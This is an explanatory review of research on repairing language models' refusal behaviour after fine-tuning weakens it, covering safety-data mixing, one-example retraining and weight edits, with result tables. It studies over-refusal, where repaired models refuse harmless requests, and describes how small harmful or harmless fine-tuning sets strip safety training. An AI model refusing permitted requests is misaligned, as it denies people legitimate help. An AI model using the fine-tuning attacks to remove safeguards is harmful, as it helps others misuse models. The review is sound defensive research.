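# Restoring safety with small amounts of safety data across model sizes

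## How fine-tuning erodes refusal, and what counts as recovery

Safety restoration means repairing a language model's refusal behaviour after further training has weakened it. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. Customers then train the same models further for tasks such as writing database queries or summarising dialogues, which often weakens or removes the refusals. Repeating all the safety training for every customised copy would cost too much, so researchers look for repairs that need only a few examples, in some cases a single one. It is harder to establish whether larger models need even fewer examples and whether the restored refusals are as durable as the originals, and the answers depend a good deal on what counts as recovery.

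### Where refusal comes from

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which teaches it to write about harmful subjects along with everything else. Safety training later teaches it to refuse harmful requests.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts paired with the answers they want, then adjust the model's weights (the numbers it computes with) to make each answer more probable given its prompt. Formally, training minimises the sum of −log p(answer | prompt) over all examples. A safety example pairs a harmful request with a safe answer, usually a refusal. Developers can use the same code to teach a model SQL, remove its refusals or restore them, depending on which answers they put in the data.

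Preference training uses two answers per prompt, a preferred one and a rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simple version, DPO, which needs no reinforcement learning. For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

−log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

π is the probability under the model being trained, π_ref is that under a frozen reference model (normally a copy made before training), σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the refusal gains more probability, relative to the frozen copy, than the harmful answer does. The reference model also tends to keep the trained model close to its old behaviour, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

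Either kind of training can update all the weights or train only a small addition to them. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the best-known way to train only an addition, which is to freeze the weights and train small low-rank matrices that add to them. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

OLMo 3 7B is an open model whose developers released the intermediate versions, so researchers can measure how much each training stage contributes to refusal. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave these versions harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test set. The pre-trained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. Supervised fine-tuning lowered this to 3.0% in the instruction-following branch, DPO raised it again, and it was 3.9% after reinforcement learning. In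 this model, at least, the improvement came almost entirely from supervised fine-tuning.

Refusal is a slightly dated measure of safety. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much safe help as it can on borderline requests, whereas older training taught models to either answer or refuse. If someone damaged such a model's safety training and then repaired it by training the model on flat refusals, the model might pass a harmfulness test and still behave quite differently from before.

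### How fine-tuning removes it

Researchers usually measure the damage by the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully, according to a judge. A lower ASR means a safer model. The original model is the safety-trained model before the fine-tuning that damages it, and the damaged model is the same model afterwards.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. The fine-tuning cost under $0.20 through OpenAI's service. Ten examples with no toxic content, written to make the model put obedience first, had much the same effect. Ordinary instruction data also weakened refusal, but less.

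Two later papers measured how much fine-tuning on 100 examples raises the ASR of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, raised it from 1.5% to 95.5% using harmful questions with harmful answers. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, raised it from 6.2% to 75.4% using harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction set. They trace the loss of safety to the model's last layers.

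Harmless fine-tuning can do anything from slight to severe damage, depending on the training method, the number of examples and the task. Guo and colleagues got their harmless figure by updating all the weights, so aggressively that the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6 to 55.0. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left the ASR at 2.4%, and it took 5,000 examples to raise it to 44.8%. *Safety at One Shot* reports that fine-tuning the same model on school mathematics raised its ASR only to 7.6%, while fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised it to 30.9%.

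Harmful data damages safety more reliably, with exceptions. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compromised Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B using LoRA and 13 unsafe examples, but Gemma 2 9B withstood all four of their supervised methods and was compromised mainly by ORPO, a preference method. Newer models can still be compromised. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on 100 harmful examples for five passes, after which only 3% of its answers to harmful prompts were safe.

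### Test sets, judges and over-refusal

Studies in this field often use two sets of harmful requests. HEx-PHI, which Qi and colleagues built from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI, has 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories. AdvBench has 520. A low attack success rate (ASR) on one set doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse other harmful requests. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) found fine-tuned models with a low ASR on AdvBench that still answered many harmful queries of particular types, and introduced a 400-query set, DirectHarm4, to test for this.

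The judge is normally another language model. Some judges only label answers as harmful or harmless. Others score harmfulness from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (it fulfils the request completely), and researchers then report either the average score or the harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers that score 5. If a model gave a loosely related answer that scored 3 to every harmful request, its average score would be 3 but its harmfulness rate would be zero.

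Both starting figures for Llama 3.1 8B above, 1.5% and 6.2%, come from HEx-PHI, but one was scored by a purpose-built classifier and the other by GPT-4o mini. This probably explains part of the gap, though generation settings can also change the rate. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 1.7B with identical weights and found that 31.7% of final answers were unsafe with step-by-step reasoning switched off, compared with 40.8% with it on. An ASR is therefore meaningful only when compared with another ASR from the same set-up.

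A model can also get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for milder forms of this fault, known as over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. It has 250 safe prompts, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats refusing too little and refusing too much as two forms of the same drift.

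### The recovered share

A restored model is a damaged model after a repair. To compare repairs across models that started in different places and suffered different amounts of damage, it helps to express the repair as a fraction of the damage:

recovered share = (ASR damaged − ASR restored) / (ASR damaged − ASR original)

A hypothetical model answers 4% of harmful requests at first, 84% after fine-tuning and 12% after a repair. Fine-tuning raised its attack success rate (ASR) by 80 points and the repair lowered it by 72, so the recovered share is 72/80, or 0.9. The share would be 1 if the repair returned the ASR to 4%, and 84/80, or 1.05, if it lowered the ASR to 0%, because the model would then answer fewer harmful requests than it did before fine-tuning.

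Such values occur in practice. The table applies the formula to ASRs from *Safety at One Shot*, where the repair was training on one safety example.

| Model | Damage from | Original | Damaged | Restored | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 harmful examples | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 1.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 harmful examples | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 harmful examples | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 | 1.02 |
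| Llama 3.1 8B | school mathematics | 1.5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 1.25 |
| Mistral 7B | school mathematics | 23.6 | 29.4 | 16.4 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | school mathematics | 12.1 | 14.5 | 9.1 | 2.25 |

Every share is above 1. For Llama the excess is tiny in absolute terms, since 1.5% of 330 requests is five requests. Mistral was fairly permissive as released, and the repair made it stricter than that. This may be an improvement, or the model may now refuse more of everything, including harmless requests like the one about the can of coke. ASR can't be used to distinguish the two. Scores on mathematics or SQL are little help either, because such questions rarely resemble harmful ones. Distinguishing them requires running a test like XSTest on both the original and the restored model.

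The last two rows also show that the measure is less reliable where fine-tuning did little damage, because the denominator is small and a few requests can change the result substantially. The extreme case is Gemma 2 9B in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, where most of the attacks had failed. There was almost nothing to recover, and three of the six repair methods made the model less safe than it was before the repair. A recovered share is best read alongside the three ASRs.

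### Examples and updates

The data needed for recovery is the smallest number of safety examples that brings a damaged model's ASR to within a stated margin of its original level. The choice of margin can change this number. If the invented model above gets down to 6% with ten examples and 4% with fifty, it needs ten examples with a two-point margin but fifty with no margin.

The amount of training depends on the batch size and the number of epochs (full passes through the data) as well as the number of examples. The model's weights are updated once per batch, so the number of updates is the number of batches per epoch times the number of epochs. *Safety at One Shot* trains on a single example for ten epochs, which makes ten updates. Guo and colleagues used ten safety examples to bring the ASR down to 0% after the 100-example Alpaca damage. At their stated settings for repair training (batches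 of eight, five epochs), ten examples make two batches per epoch, so this repair also took ten updates despite using ten times as much data. After damage from 5,000 Alpaca examples, they used fifty safety examples, which makes 35 updates.

Comparisons of how much data two models need should therefore use the same number of updates for both, or at least report the number, along with the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates. The number of examples can also understate the work involved. *Safety at One Shot* used a single example, but selected it from 256 candidates. Latif and colleagues restored a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model using 30 training prompts, but their method tests 30 randomly altered copies of the model for each update. With one answer per prompt, each update requires grading 900 answers.

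### Three questions about a repair

Restoration has at least three outcomes to measure: whether refusal returns, how much usefulness the model loses in the repair, and whether the restored refusal lasts. Papers tend to report success as a single result, and the recovered share measures only whether refusal returns.

Usefulness needs its own baseline, and the choice can make a repair look better than it is. Guo and colleagues took a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra safety training and fine-tuned all its weights on 5,000 Alpaca examples, which cut its MMLU score from 63.1 to 27.6. After the repair it scored 28.1, so the repair did no harm on this test, but the model still had less than half its original score. On BoolQ, a reading test, the repair itself lowered the score from 66.5 to 55.8. The fine-tuned model is the right baseline for judging how much the repair reduces usefulness and whether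 the customer keeps the skill they paid for, while the original shows whether the model is as good as it was. The repair method also matters. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, DPO restored the safety of Llama 3.1 8B best in most cases but also did the most harm to its usefulness.

An ASR taken right after a repair doesn't measure whether the repair will last through the next round of fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues alternated damage and repair several times in that study, usefulness declined, and both the damage and the repair became harder to achieve.

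### Three kinds of repair

Reviews of the field usually sort defences by when they act. *SLDR* (2026), for instance, distinguishes methods that harden a model before fine-tuning, methods that act during it, and methods applied afterwards. Hardening is prevention, while the remaining methods can loosely be called repair and fall into three kinds.

The first approach acts during fine-tuning, most simply by mixing safety examples into the customer's data. It limits the damage rather than undoing it, and it requires control over the training run. The second approach fine-tunes the damaged model again on safety examples. The third edits the damaged model's weights without training that model further. It adds or removes a safety vector, which is a difference between two sets of weights that is meant to capture what safety training changed.

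The boundaries between the three categories are not sharp. *TRACE* trains a patch in advance on deliberately damaged copies of a model, then adds it to each customer's version. Applying the patch is a weight edit, although creating it takes a good deal of training. *HyperSafe* (2026) fits none of the three categories. It leaves the damaged weights unchanged and runs a small classifier beside the model, which sends harmful prompts to a refusal. On fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B, this cut harmful responses from between 19% and 31% to below 1%. However, anyone who has the weights can run the damaged model without the classifier.

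## Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data

The simplest way to protect refusal is to mix safety examples into the customer's data before fine-tuning. Training then proceeds as usual, and the same run teaches the new task and reinforces refusal. This adds little effort and often works well, but some sets of safety examples have no effect and a few make the model much less safe.

### Proportion and number

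Suppose a customer has N task examples and the provider adds K safety examples. Training minimises the usual loss over the combined set, which is a sum of two parts:

L = Σ_task −log p(answer | prompt) + Σ_safety −log p(safe answer | harmful request)

When K safety examples are mixed with N task examples, they make up a fraction K/(N + K) of the training set. This fraction roughly determines how much they influence the average weight update, relative to the task examples. K also limits how many different harmful requests the training can cover.

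If 500 safety examples are mixed with 20,000 task examples, they make up 2.4% of the data, and a batch of 128 contains about three of them. Ten safety examples repeated fifty times each would give the same proportion but cover only ten requests. With 2,000 task examples instead of 20,000, the same 500 safety examples would make up 20% of the data. Published experiments use proportions from 0.25% to at least 20%, so "a few hundred examples" can be a very different share of the data in two papers.

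### The original experiment

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They took LLaMA 7B, a pre-trained model with no safety training, and fine-tuned it with LoRA for four epochs on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. The harmful requests in the safety examples came from an Anthropic collection of conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers out of a model. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded the requests as instructions and wrote the safe answers, most of them refusals.

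With no safety data, 44 of the first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. The average harmfulness score began to fall with 100 safety examples and was substantially lower with 500 to 1,000. Usefulness barely changed, with the model scoring 77.2 on the BoolQ reading test without safety data and 77.1 with 2,000 safety examples. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B showed similar patterns, though the paper did not examine whether the number of examples needed changes with model size.

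These results show how much data it takes to teach refusal to a model that never had it, and preserving existing refusal probably takes less. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, added 100 random safety examples from the same source to 20,000 Alpaca examples and fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3 8B. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, the pre-trained version scored 1.80 afterwards and the safety-trained version scored 0.83. The paper gives no scores for these two models without safety data, so the added examples may not explain the whole gap.

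Bianchi and colleagues also found two problems with adding safety data. The first was over-refusal. They tested their models on 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, and the model with 2,000 safety examples responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of them. They suspected that the training set had too few harmless prompts that look dangerous for the model to learn to tell them apart from harmful ones.

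The second problem was how the safety examples were phrased. The team trained some models on the original questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", and others on matching instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." Models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on instructions. An even mixture of the two worked about as well as instructions alone. Phrasing also affected test results. Even the model trained without safety data gave safe answers to questions that began "Do you think that", but it wrote the harmful text when instructed to. A provider who trains and tests only on questions could therefore overestimate how safe a model is.

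### Choosing the examples

The provider's choice of safety examples should matter if a small number of them has to cover a wide range of harm. Pham and colleagues sorted the pool of safety examples from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* into four types: refusals of harmful requests, safe but cooperative answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and normal answers to harmless requests. The pool includes the last two types because some of the original "harmful" questions were not really harmful. They added 50 examples of one type at a time to 20,000 Alpaca examples, and refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most.

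They then compared random selection with selecting only such refusals, in equal numbers from each category of harm. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) for Llama 2 7B on harmful requests from SALAD-Bench that were strengthened with attack techniques. Without safety data, the ASR was about 58%.

| Safety examples added to 20,000 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 350 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
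| Random selection, ASR (%) | 50.7 | 38.7 | 27.4 | 14.4 | 10.5 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Refusals balanced by category, ASR (%) | 46.9 | 31.4 | 20.4 | 11.9 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 6.3 |

Balanced refusals did better than random selection at all seven sizes, but the confidence intervals overlap at every size except 150. By interpolation between the columns, about 200 randomly selected examples would match 150 balanced refusals. Needing fewer examples is useful if they are expensive, but a provider with 500 random examples gains little from selecting balanced refusals.

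The main result in the abstract is also less impressive than it looks. The abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% more data, but the matching result in the paper used 100 examples in 20,000, which is 0.5%, and 100 random examples already reduced harmfulness by 22%.

### Safety data that raises the attack success rate

Choosing the right safety examples matters far more when the pool they come from is poor. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three safety-trained models on seven harmless tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, translation and code. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 70 to 100 per task, and trained with LoRA for one epoch. The safety examples came from two public datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis. DataRx is their method for choosing examples. The table shows the ASR averaged over the seven tasks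 and three test sets.

| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

Random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled Llama 3's attack success rate, while the same number from Aegis cut it by more than half. In a run on school mathematics, safety got worse still as the proportion of BeaverTails examples increased.

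This is probably because many BeaverTails entries are not safety examples in the sense used here. One pairs a question about slipping an insect into someone's food with an answer that plays along, and training on such a pair teaches the model to comply. Pham and colleagues had already had GPT-4o mini rewrite unsafe BeaverTails answers as refusals, which gave them about 3,000 examples for roughly $0.70. At every size they tried, training on these examples led to a lower ASR than training on random entries that BeaverTails labels as safe.

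DataRx leaves the answers alone and looks for examples that supply something the model lacks. It first runs the model on 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 with harmful answers. At each layer it records the hidden state, the list of numbers that the model computes at that point, and averages these into a refusal centre C_r and a compliance centre C_c. Any pair d of a request and an answer then gets a refusal score at that layer:

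s(d) = cos(h(d), C_r) − cos(h(d), C_c)

Here h(d) is the hidden state at the end of the pair, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For each candidate, the model writes its own answer to the harmful request. DataRx scores the request once with the dataset's safe answer and once with the model's own answer, subtracts the second score from the first, and averages the difference over all layers. The provider adds the candidates with the largest average differences to the fine-tuning data.

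If the model already refuses a request, the two scores nearly cancel. A question about robbing the Louvre, which the model refused, got −0.02. A question about defacing Mount Rushmore got 0.24 because the model's own answer contained harmful suggestions.

A simpler experiment supports the same idea. Zhang and colleagues divided harmful requests from Aegis into ones the model refused and ones it answered unsafely, then paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models, training on the requests answered unsafely led to a lower ASR than training on the refused ones. Because the paired refusals were identical, the difference must have come from the requests.

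The comparison with random selection makes DataRx look better than it is, because DataRx selects only from refusals of harmful requests, whereas random selection draws from all the examples. Pham and colleagues' balanced selection has the same restriction as DataRx, and with BeaverTails it brought Llama 3 down from 59.2% to 27.9%, compared with 13.7% for DataRx. So about two thirds of the improvement came from filtering or from balancing the categories, and the rest from the more elaborate scoring. With Aegis, balanced selection reached 6.0% and DataRx 4.3%. Another table in the paper gives the DataRx results for Llama 3 as 17.2% with BeaverTails and 5.5% with Aegis, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence that one method is better.

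Poor selection can also make a good dataset less effective. When Zhang and colleagues selected the Aegis examples with the longest answers, the attack success rate against Llama 3 rose to 53.7%. A long answer to a harmful request is probably less likely to be a plain refusal.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Random Aegis examples cut Mistral's ASR from 90.3% to 27.9% after fine-tuning on school mathematics, but only from 81.9% to 80.7% after fine-tuning on code and from 67.5% to 66.7% after translation. Rewriting the safety examples in the style of the task didn't help with code. The paper offers no explanation, but 1% of safety data may not protect a model fine-tuned for programming.

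### Where the gains level off

In the Llama 2 results above, going from 50 to 500 random examples lowered the ASR by 42 points, and the next 500 lowered it by less than two. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, found a similar plateau in a newer model. They fine-tuned the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca, then trained it on safety examples in a separate second stage rather than mixing the two datasets. The share of unsafe answers to harmful requests was 2.75% with 600 safety examples, 1.0% with 1,000 and 0.7% with 1,800.

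The over-refusal rate stayed between 11% and 13% throughout, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that it grows with the amount of safety data. But the harmful test requests in this experiment came from the same dataset as the training requests, and the harmless ones came from a single source. On five public over-refusal tests, a model trained on 2,400 safety examples refused 56% of harmless prompts on average. In *DataRx*, over-refusal also generally rose as the ASR fell.

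Li and colleagues reduced over-refusal by adding look-alikes, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* had lacked. A language model rewrote harmless prompts to sound more dangerous until a safety classifier flagged them. The same model, under different instructions, checked that the prompts were still harmless and wrote helpful answers to them. They then replaced half of the 2,400 safety examples with these look-alikes. Average over-refusal fell from 56% to 28%, while unsafe answers rose from 2.1% to 4.4%. Training on look-alikes alone left 27% of answers unsafe, so they can't replace safety examples entirely.

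The team chose its safety examples with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's hidden states into a large number of features, many of which people can interpret. They looked for features that activate more often on harmful requests than on ordinary ones, such as one for biological weapons, then picked requests that covered as many of these features as possible per word. With 1,200 examples, this method reduced the rate of unsafe answers to the attack prompts in SALAD-Bench to 10.0%, compared with 19.7% for random selection. On plain harmful requests, the difference was about one or two percentage points. As with balanced refusals, the benefit comes from covering more kinds of harm with the same number of examples.

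### Refusals or reasons

The wording of the safe answers also affects over-refusal. Most safety examples open with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then explain why. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the two parts. They took 256 safety examples from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, had a larger model rewrite the answers in several formats, and mixed each version with 1,024 Alpaca examples. They fine-tuned four pre-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for ten epochs. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmful requests from two test sets, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from two others, XSTest and OKTest.

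| Format of the safe answers | AdvBench (%) | MaliciousInstruct (%) | XSTest, harmless (%) | OKTest, harmless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reason | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Refusal only | 3 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
| Reason only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Reason that names the request | 4 | 5 | 80 | 72 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 2 | 4 | 44 | 46 |

Leaving out the refusal phrase made the model refuse far fewer harmless requests. The version trained on refusals with reasons declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the version trained on reasons alone gave instructions. When asked how to blow up a house, the version trained on reasons alone said that this was illegal and dangerous and offered no help.

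The last row of the table suggests that the fixed opening causes much of the problem, whatever its wording. "Thank you for asking!" is unrelated to refusal, yet it brought back most of the over-refusal. Kim and Kim think that training ties a repeated opening to surface features of the harmful requests, such as particular words. To test this, they added refusal phrases only to the roughly 51 training answers whose requests contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless requests containing it fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance with requests containing "drug" or "steal" didn't change. The effect was less clear for "money", because compliance with requests containing it fell whichever word they chose.

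A single sentence of reasoning, about as long as a refusal phrase, worked roughly as well as the full explanation, so length doesn't explain the advantage of including reasons.

Safety may be slightly worse, since compliance with MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6%. The size of the increase depends partly on the judge. With GPT-5.1 as the judge instead of Llama 3.3 70B, compliance rose from 0% to 2%. The advantage of reasons held in models from 2 to 72 billion parameters, and in runs with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples.

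All of these models started without safety training, and in the main experiments safety examples made up a fifth of their data. It is unclear whether reasons help as much when they make up 1% of a customer's data and the model already opens its refusals with an apology. Developers who switch to reasons would also need a suitable judge, because a test that looks for phrases like "I'm sorry" would count these answers as compliance.

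### What mixing requires

Mixing in safety examples requires control of the training run. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can add them to every job, and a well-intentioned developer can add them to their own. Nobody can force someone who has downloaded the weights to add them. The better selection methods require slightly more. DataRx, for example, needs access to the model's hidden states and has to generate an answer to every candidate request.

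The experiments above also used harmless task data. Harmful customer data is a harder problem, because the customer's examples and the safety examples then teach opposite answers to similar requests, and a 1% share of refusals could easily be too small to keep the model safe. Finally, the provider has to add the safety examples before fine-tuning. To use mixing after a fine-tuned model turns out to be unsafe, the provider has to go back to the original model and repeat the whole run on all the customer's examples, which could number 20,000.

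## Retraining a damaged model on a few safety examples

A provider can also repair the model after fine-tuning, without changing the fine-tuning run or going back to the customer's data. The usual method is a short second round of supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals. In the best published results, a single example is enough to restore safety, but another team got much worse results with the same repair. The evidence comes from open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and two OpenAI models of undisclosed size, apart from some runs on larger versions of Llama 2.

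### Choosing one example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues treat the choice of examples as a two-level optimisation problem. The inner level repairs the damaged model by fine-tuning it on the selected examples. The outer level searches for the selection that makes the repaired model behave like the original model on harmful requests and like the damaged model on the customer's task.

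Let θ₀ be the original weights, θ* the damaged weights, and w a list of zeros and ones in which wᵢ = 1 means that candidate i is selected. The inner problem is

θ(w) = argmin_θ Σᵢ −wᵢ log π_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ), starting from θ*

where xᵢ is a harmful request and yᵢ its refusal. The outer problem is

min_w E_harm[ KL(π_θ₀ ‖ π_θ(w)) ] + E_task[ KL(π_θ* ‖ π_θ(w)) ] + λ‖w‖²

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. E_harm averages it over harmful requests, and E_task averages it over prompts from the customer's task. The last term, weighted by a constant λ, penalises selecting many examples. If the provider fixes the number of examples at one, ‖w‖² is always 1, so this term has no effect on the choice.

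The task term discourages repairs that erase the skill the customer paid for. But it covers only prompts from that task, so it would not penalize a repaired model that refused to say where to buy a can of coke, as long as the model still wrote good SQL.

The team collected 256 candidate examples in 11 categories of harm. Most of the requests came from the Anthropic collection that Bianchi and colleagues had used, and Llama 2 7B wrote the refusals. The selected request asks how to bypass system security checks, and its refusal is two short sentences. The team used this one example in all its main experiments, training for ten epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. A provider who did the same would need to run the selection only once.

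### Recovery from up to 1,000 harmful examples

The team damaged three open models with 100, 500 or 1,000 harmful examples and repaired each with the same refusal. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI after the damage and after the repair.

| Harmful examples | Llama 3.1 8B (originally 1.5%) | Mistral 7B (originally 23.6%) | Qwen2.5 7B (originally 12.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95.5 → 0.0 | 98.5 → 16.4 | 98.8 → 10.0 |
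| 500 | 98.5 → 0.0 | 99.1 → 16.4 | 99.1 → 10.3 |
| 1,000 | 99.4 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 17.0 | 100.0 → 10.6 |

Mistral's recovered share is 1.10 with 100 harmful examples and 1.09 with 1,000, so ten times as much harmful data made almost no difference.

The repair also worked when the harmful data was designed to counter it. In one test, the fine-tuning set included the repair question itself with a harmful answer, and the ASRs after the repair were 0.0%, 16.4% and 10.3%. The highest ASR after repair was 22.8%, for Mistral trained on harmful answers with misleading endings, which was slightly below the model's original rate.

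The repair never lowered a model's score on the customer's task (SQL, school mathematics or dialogue summaries) by more than 0.3 points. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on SQL had raised its ASR from 0% to 15.4%, and the repair brought it back to 0% in 0.02 GPU hours, or just over a minute. Of the seven other defences the team tried on this model, only STAR-DSS also reached 0%, and it added 2.45 GPU hours.

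The same paper reports repairing GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. SQL training had raised the model's ASR from 0% to 12.4%, and training on 100 harmful examples had raised it to 96.4%. The repair brought both back to 0%, and in the SQL case the model's MMLU score stayed within 0.1 points. The service requires at least ten examples, so the repair used ten, but the paper does not say whether these were ten different examples or ten copies of one. Either way, the result shows that a provider can repair a large commercial model this way without direct access to the weights.

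### How much the choice matters

To test how much the choice of example matters, Zhang and colleagues took a version of Llama 2 7B with an attack success rate of 95.2% and repaired it with one example at a time. Eleven examples each dealt with a specific kind of harm, and three were more general, such as a refusal to explain how to "cause damage".

| Subject of the one safety example | ASR after repair (%) |
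|---|---|
| General (three examples) | 0.0, 0.0 and 0.3 |
| Illegal activity | 0.6 |
| Privacy violation | 1.2 |
| Fraud or deception | 3.0 |
| Physical harm | 3.3 |
| Child abuse | 3.3 |
| Political campaigning | 5.8 |
| Adult content | 8.2 |
| Hate, harassment or violence | 12.4 |
| Economic harm | 12.4 |
| Tailored financial advice | 15.2 |
| Malware | 16.4 |

Because this model's original ASR was 0%, even the worst example, a refusal to write ransomware, had a recovered share of 0.83. The eleven specific examples left an average ASR of 7.4%. So training on almost any refusal restores most of the lost safety, and choosing a good example restores the rest. The table has only one example per category, so we can't tell from it whether malware refusals generally work less well or only this one did.

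The source of the example mattered little. The team ran its selection method on 10,000 entries from each of three public safety datasets, then repaired the models with the example selected from each. It also had four other models write the refusal. Llama 3.1 8B ended at or below 0.9% every time, Mistral between 14.1% and 19.6%, and Qwen2.5 between 9.8% and 11.7%.

One of these examples pairs "Tell me something bad" with a claim not to understand the question. Although this isn't really a refusal, it brought Llama 3.1 8B down to 0%. This result fits the idea that a repair reactivates refusals the model had already learned. The team also supports this idea with an analysis of training gradients.

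The paper recommends using a single example even when more are available. In tests on models fine-tuned on SQL and 100 harmful examples, adding more safety examples barely improved safety but noticeably lowered SQL accuracy. Longer training may partly explain this. If the number of epochs stays at ten, more examples usually mean more updates, and the paper doesn't separate the two effects.

### Over-refusal after the repair

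Zhang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, and few prompts in their usefulness tests look dangerous. Their appendix mentions over-refusal only for a related method that adds a safety correction directly to the weights. When the correction was too strong, the model began refusing harmless prompts and its task score dropped. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which compares repair methods, lists the one-example paper among those that rarely report ASR together with over-refusal or capability.

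This omission matters because Mistral and Qwen2.5 were stricter after the repair than they were originally. The outer selection problem counts any departure from the original model's behaviour on harmful requests as an error, whether the repaired model is too lax or too strict. But the repair only trains the model on a refusal for ten epochs, and nothing in that loss stops it from becoming too strict.

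The sample answers in the appendix are also concerning. When asked about making a pipe bomb, the original Llama 3.1 8B declined and explained that explosive devices are illegal and extremely dangerous. The repaired model declined in two short sentences and ended with "Please follow safety guidelines", which is almost exactly how the repair example ends. It seems to have learned the example's wording along with the refusal. Kim and Kim found that a fixed opening phrase causes much of the over-refusal in models trained on hundreds of safety examples. Ten updates on a single example may do less harm, especially to a model that has already learned to tell harmless requests from harmful ones, but the published scores don't show whether this is true.

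*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem with safety repairs. A repair can block the prompts in the test set but still fail on close variants, or block harmless prompts that share their wording. Researchers can't tell a precise repair from a blunt one using overall attack success and refusal rates, so the benchmark collects 400 specific failures, sorted by model, for them to repair.

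### When one example is not enough

The abstract of *Safety at One Shot* states that recovery works regardless of the number of harmful examples. Li and colleagues tested this when they used the one-example repair as a baseline for *TRACE*. They trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B on harmful data for five epochs, applied the repair, and tested the models on StrongReject, another set of harmful requests. They report the percentage of safe answers, converted to ASRs in the table.

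| Harmful examples | Llama 3.1 8B, damaged → restored (%) | Qwen3.5-9B, damaged → restored (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82 → 0 | 97 → 64 |
| 500 | 90 → 33 | 95 → 47 |
| 1,000 | 89 → 87 | 98 → 98 |

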